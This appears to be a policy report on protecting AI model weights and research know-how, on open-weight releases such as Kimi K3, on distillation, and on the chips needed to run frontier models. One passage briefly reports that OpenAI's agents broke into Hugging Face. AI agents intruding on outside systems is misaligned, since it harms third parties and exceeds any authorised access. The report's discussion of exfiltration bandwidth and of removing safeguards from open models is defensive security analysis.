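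Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers and that helped design the interviews. This is a reason for caution about the ranking of security testing standards as second for cost-effectiveness. The paper does not list the hardware projects among Irregular's disclosed interests.

### Limits on outgoing data

Even a thief who gets past the other defences has to move a very large file. The time this takes is

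seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

Transferring one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

A limit on outgoing data works if it makes transferring the weights take longer than the developer needs to notice and stop the theft. A two-hour transfer could finish overnight, while a nine-day transfer would give the security team more than a week to investigate. This assumes that the limit covers all data leaving the servers that hold the weights, and that no single administrator can raise it.

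But answers to customers leave by the same route. A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits, so 10 megabits a second can carry about 310,000 tokens a second. At full efficiency, an accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second generates about 500 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model. A 10-megabit limit would therefore suit a group of about 600 accelerators that produce only text. Images and video would need much more bandwidth.

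A service with 60,000 accelerators would need a limit of about 1 gigabit a second, and at that rate a thief could steal the weights in two hours. The developer could divide the service into 100 groups with a 10-megabit limit each, but every group would need its own copy of the weights. Tight limits on data thus conflict with the advice to keep few copies. Encryption in use eases this conflict because a copy that only the chip can read is less dangerous.

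Developers also have legitimate reasons to move weights, such as sending a new model to a second data centre. At 10 megabits a second, that would take the same nine days. They therefore need a faster route for approved transfers, which becomes one of the most important things to guard.

### What security costs

The main drawback of these measures for research is delay. An engineer who wants to examine a model's weights has to file a request, wait for approval and work through restricted software. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity", according to Conger in *Autonomous Threat*.

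The cost rises steeply at the highest levels. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5, the level meant to resist a state's top-priority operations, within about three years of May 2025. Thiergart nevertheless thinks that several standard government methods would not work for AI companies:

- Security clearances take too long.
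- Many of the best technical staff are not American citizens.
- Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would cost too much productivity.
- Few engineers would agree to live beside a remote data centre.

Thiergart says it is also an open question whether a developer could run inference at SL5. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between selling access to its best model and protecting that model from the strongest states. It might keep the best model for internal research and sell a weaker one under looser security. That would reduce its income and leave the public and outside researchers knowing less about what the best models could do.

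### What the companies promise

Anthropic has changed its promises the most. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

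Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic is keeping its existing safeguards, and its security must now also protect against insiders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry and wants protection against insiders to extend to chief executives. Anthropic updated the policy again in May.

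Anthropic's reason, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises it, is that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind less careful rivals, which it thinks would make the world less safe. A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose three developers have similar models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is

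1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A thief who wants any advanced model can take it from the least secure developer. If only one of the three developers cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance of a theft from at least one of them falls only to 20%, compared with 3% if all three do so.

The argument is weaker for a developer whose model is clearly the best. A thief could not get the same abilities elsewhere, so that developer's security would matter a great deal even if nobody else improved. A company that improves its security also shows others that doing so is practical.

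The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's security levels, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", and sets out its own security controls instead of using RAND's levels. This makes the two companies' commitments hard to compare, because readers cannot tell which class of attacker OpenAI's controls are meant to stop. Bengio and colleagues found that some other developers had made no public commitments on security.

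### What outsiders can check

No laboratory publishes an independent rating of its security level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps doing some work on SL4, and that a few were much further behind. The estimate was a personal impression from talking to the companies and is now a year and a half old. If the estimate was right, most leading laboratories could stop a skilled hacker acting alone but were only beginning to defend against organised criminals and their own employees.

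Outsiders can read a company's policy and see whether it has changed, but they cannot see how many copies of the weights exist, how many employees can read them or how often the second person who must approve a request refuses it. In April 2026, American senators sent nine AI developers identical letters with nine questions about security. The senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese agents from stealing their models and whether they would tell the government about a threat, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators also asked how many Chinese citizens had privileged access to weights.

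Companies have a fair reason to keep some details of their defences private, because a full description would also help attackers. An independent reviewer could examine the defences and report only the conclusions. Anthropic's policy provides for regular risk reports and external review, but thezvi points out that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews.

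Reviewers could confirm that a company has the security measures it describes, but would find it much harder to confirm that those measures would stop a state. A standard state operation, as RAND defines it, can last a year, while a security test usually lasts a few weeks. Passing such a test shows that a company can resist roughly the attackers that SL2 and perhaps SL3 are meant to stop.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

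All these defences rely on weights being a large file in a known place. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include methods for preparing training data, improving a model after its main training and running it faster. The insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot secure them all in one place.

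Many of these ideas can also be described in very little text. A description of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, so it could leave a server in 80 seconds even at 100 bits a second, the limit that RAND's Sella Nevo suggested for servers that hold weights. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could leak in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

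Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. A developer that stole a full year of a rival's methods could therefore get as much from its accelerators as it would otherwise get from almost three times as many. For a Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips, this might be worth more than one stolen model, because the model would soon be out of date, while the methods can improve several generations of models. But a rival may also discover the same methods independently, sometimes within weeks, in which case stealing them gains little.

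The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from RAND's 2024 work on weights, and six were added because people can pass on an idea by talking or by letting someone see a screen. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these depend on weak procedures or employee mistakes. The experts considered human contact the most serious category.

As with weights, the study has five levels of protection, here called insight security levels (ISLs). Each adds to the levels below it:

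| Level | Some of the measures added | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important computers, private AI tools for internal tests | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments for projects, a programme against insider threats | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, two-person access to the most sensitive ideas, strict rules on travel | Severe |
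| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site | Work organised around security |

The central measure is to divide a company's secrets into compartments so that no employee knows all of them, which limits what one spy or careless speaker can reveal. This is especially disruptive in AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. At ISL5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

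A company can choose different security levels for weights and ideas, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas. This might be sensible if it mainly fears misuse of a finished model, since an idea is harmless to the public until someone with enough chips uses it to train a model. A company that mainly wants to stay ahead of a well-equipped rival would have more reason to protect its ideas.

The study's ratings come from only 20 experts, whom RAND consulted in and after May 2025, more than a year before it published the results. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. At the higher levels, most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and similar physical protection essential, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that it was worth the money. They also disagreed about measures that would slow research. Both sides generally accepted that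 the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

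## Released weights, copied outputs and the chips needed to run them, 2023 to 2026

A model's abilities can spread even if its developer keeps the weights secure. Another company may publish weights that are nearly as good, or train its own model on the secured model's answers to customers, which is called distillation. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models and then publishing the resulting models.

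| Route | What the recipient gets | What is missing | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The exact model, possibly before its release | Chips, the developer's support and any legal way to sell the model openly | No, once the thief has made copies |
| Release | The exact model, usually with code and a licence | Chips and, in most cases, the training data | No, though the developer can withhold later versions |
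| Distillation | Answers from which to train a similar model | The original weights, a capable model to start from, and chips for training | No, though the developer can close the accounts that collected the answers |

Someone who steals a model's weights has to find chips privately to run them. Cloud companies will run a published model for anyone who pays, so its users need no chips of their own. In that respect, a release spreads a model's abilities further than most thefts would. The 2023 LLaMA leak was close to a release because the weights soon became public.

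### From monitoring open weights to Kimi K3

The US executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024 NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, recommended monitoring these models instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare open models with closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

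The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. By 2026, however, the leading open models were Chinese, and American limits on publishing weights would not have applied to their developers.

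The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the gap was small on general tests. Rogin and Frankel report that K3 scored 57 on a widely used index of AI benchmarks, three points below the best closed American model.

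An independent British test found K3's hacking skills far behind those of the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts with the low price of DeepSeek's R1 a year and a half earlier.

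### The argument over publishing weights

On July 24, while the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and about two dozen other organisations published an open letter supporting open models. OpenAI and Google signed within a day or so, and Amazon signed later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the letter, does not list Anthropic as a signatory.

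Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI should be great for hardware. Anthropic sells access to closed models. But the arguments can be judged separately from these interests.

One argument for releasing weights is that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They can test a downloaded model as often as they like, without its developer's permission. But they usually cannot see how it came to behave as it does. For example, NVIDIA (2026) lists the size, collection and labelling of K3's training data as undisclosed.

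Defenders also need capable models. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. This is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can hinder legitimate users.

Open weights also increase competition, since any cloud company can offer the same model at a lower price. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost of renting the chips at $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens. That figure isn't directly comparable with Moonshot's prices, because it probably counts both input and output tokens and assumes the chips are heavily used. Still, the difference is large enough that rivals could easily undercut Moonshot.

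The remaining argument is independence. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access to them for almost three weeks. A company that runs K3 on its own servers doesn't face that risk.

It may, however, come to depend on Moonshot for the next version. Such dependence is a central worry of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), whose Republican chairmen published a report on November 20 about American companies' use of Chinese models. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace.

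Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, but its records also exclude every company that runs a model privately.

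Uren finds the committees vague about the danger to these companies, since any model can have hidden flaws. DoorDash, for example, treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

The case against releasing model weights is stronger when the concern is misuse by others. The committees estimate that removing a published model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that in US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

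In September 2026 an American developer reported that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The company that made the comparison has an interest in warning about open rivals, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. Zhipu cannot withdraw downloaded copies or add safeguards to them.

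The committees also cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The breaches suggest that an open model was capable enough for the attack, though the attacker might have succeeded with a different model.

Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and start a national programme for American open-weight models. A ban would reduce the government's dependence on Chinese developers but would not stop criminals from downloading their models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes bans and compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers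 took over markets elsewhere. An American open-weight model would address the concern about dependence, but it would increase the risk of misuse if it were as capable as Zhipu's model and its safeguards were as easy to remove.

### How much of a model came from distillation?

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's leading model without permission usually violates its terms of use.

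The accusations became official in April 2026, when a White House memo described industrial-scale distillation through proxy accounts, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In July, White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the time it published K3's weights. The House committees wrote in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. Part of the committees' report is classified, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence.

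A campaign of this kind is hard to spot because it can look like ordinary use. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost a developer $150,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, that is 100,000 tokens per account a day, which a busy programmer might use. The text would fill only about 40 gigabytes, so the limits on outgoing data that protect the weights would not stop the copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information to detect such campaigns, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

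Account records can show how many answers a developer collected, but not how much its model learned from them. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. That would make sense for hacking, since closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves few answers to copy. But the same gaps could appear if Moonshot had trained K3 less on those subjects.

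K3's design could not have come from a chatbot's answers, because they do not reveal how to build a model that is more efficient than its predecessor. In most of its layers, K3 keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a record of every earlier token, so very long texts take less memory. The engineers behind SGLang, a program for running models, had to rebuild much of its memory management for K3 (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot says the new design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power as K2's did.

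Measuring how much of K3's ability came from distillation would require training K3 again without the disputed answers and comparing the two models. Only Moonshot has the data to do that, and the experiment would be very expensive. Transformer therefore treats the share as unknown and questions how much sanctions for distillation would achieve. If the share is small, Moonshot could do nearly as well without Claude's answers. Even if it is large, Moonshot needed thousands of accelerators to train a model that could learn from those answers.

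### How many chips does a copy need?

At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because it stores some numbers more precisely. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory:

1,560 ÷ 288 ≈ 5.4

Six B300s can therefore hold the weights, but in practice running a copy takes eight, because the chips also have to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, another program for running models, describes K3 as barely fitting into one eight-chip B300 server and gives a minimum of 16 chips for the older B200. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, which are older still, at a rental price of $64 an hour.

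Serving many users depends on speed as well as memory. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip, and SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 on B300s when each user received 50 tokens a second. Both figures may include tokens that the model only read, so 1,000 written tokens a second is a safer assumption. The number of chips is then

chips = users × tokens per user per day × peak factor ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip)

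where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose a million people each ask ten questions a day, K3 writes 3,000 tokens per question including its reasoning, and demand at the busiest time is three times the average:

1,000,000 × 30,000 × 3 ÷ (86,400 × 1,000) ≈ 1,040

At 50 tokens a second each, 20 agents working around the clock share a chip. The table uses a rental price of $3 per chip an hour, the highest of the three that SemiAnalysis gives for the B300.

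| Use of K3 | B300s needed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a small group | 8 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 agents | 50 | $1.3 million |
| 10,000 agents | 500 | $13 million |
| One million daily users | 1,040 | $27 million |
| One million agents | 50,000 | $1.3 billion |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs, which lowers the number of chips needed, but they also read much more than they write, which raises it. Small installations are also less efficient. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 accelerators, and in an eight-chip server the weights alone take up two-thirds of the memory.

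A chip shortage limits how widely a model can be used much more than whether its owner can run it at all. If the owner of 1,040 B300s lost 90% of them, the remaining 104 could still hold 13 copies of K3 but could serve only about 100,000 people. The owner would be unable to run K3 only with fewer than six B300s.

### A criminal group, a company and a state

A criminal group needs only one copy of a model. Eight rented B300s cost $576 a day and, at 1,000 tokens a second each, would generate about 690 million tokens in that time. If a scam message takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning behind it, that is 690,000 messages a day, or more than 170,000 at a quarter of the speed. Export controls can't prevent this, because eight chips are too few to stand out among the millions in legal use. A cloud provider might notice, but only if it monitored what the customer ran on the chips as well as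 the bill.

For a company with a million customers, the main problem is getting enough chips. It can probably afford $27 million a year, but it may not find 1,040 B300s in a shortage. A Chinese company also faces the American limit on renting chips abroad, which is about 330 B200s in one data centre. That is enough to run 20 copies of K3 at 16 chips each, which could serve about 300,000 people if a B200 generated tokens as fast as a B300.

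A company also benefits more from a release than from a theft, because it can use the published model openly and adapt it. LMSYS trained K3 further on mathematics and raised the model's score on a competition from 43% to 77% in 12 hours. The low starting score suggests that the test restricted how much K3 could write, so the gain may not reflect new mathematical ability. But the training does show that outsiders could retrain the largest open model on the day of its release.

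States have enough chips for espionage, but not necessarily for every other use. An intelligence service could run 10,000 AI agents on about 500 B300s, a tiny share of the chips that even China has. Offering K3 to 100 million people would take about 104,000 B300s. If each B300 is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, as a B200 is in rated computing power, that is nearly three times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

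A state that steals a model or downloads a published one also doesn't need the chips to train it. The 16,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei could reportedly offer DeepSeek were far too few to train a frontier model, but they could run many copies of someone else's. Theft is therefore especially attractive to a country with few chips, although that country would still have trouble using the model throughout its economy or training a better one.

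### Smaller models weaken the limit

Many tasks don't need a model as large as K3. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, DeepSeek-V3.2 fits on two of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and each chip generates 2,816 tokens a second in a mixed workload. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, doesn't need a data centre. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), a four-bit version took up about 19 gibibytes (20 gigabytes) on one desktop machine. That left enough memory for 161 long requests at once, although the machine would answer them slowly.

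The best open models are meanwhile getting larger. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Kimi K2.5. The newest abilities may therefore need more chips each year, while better training methods and distillation move older abilities into smaller models. Chip controls can keep a new ability expensive to use at scale for a time, but they do little once a model that runs on a desktop computer has it. If a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B can build exploits as well as Zhipu's model does now, attackers will not have to rent chips.
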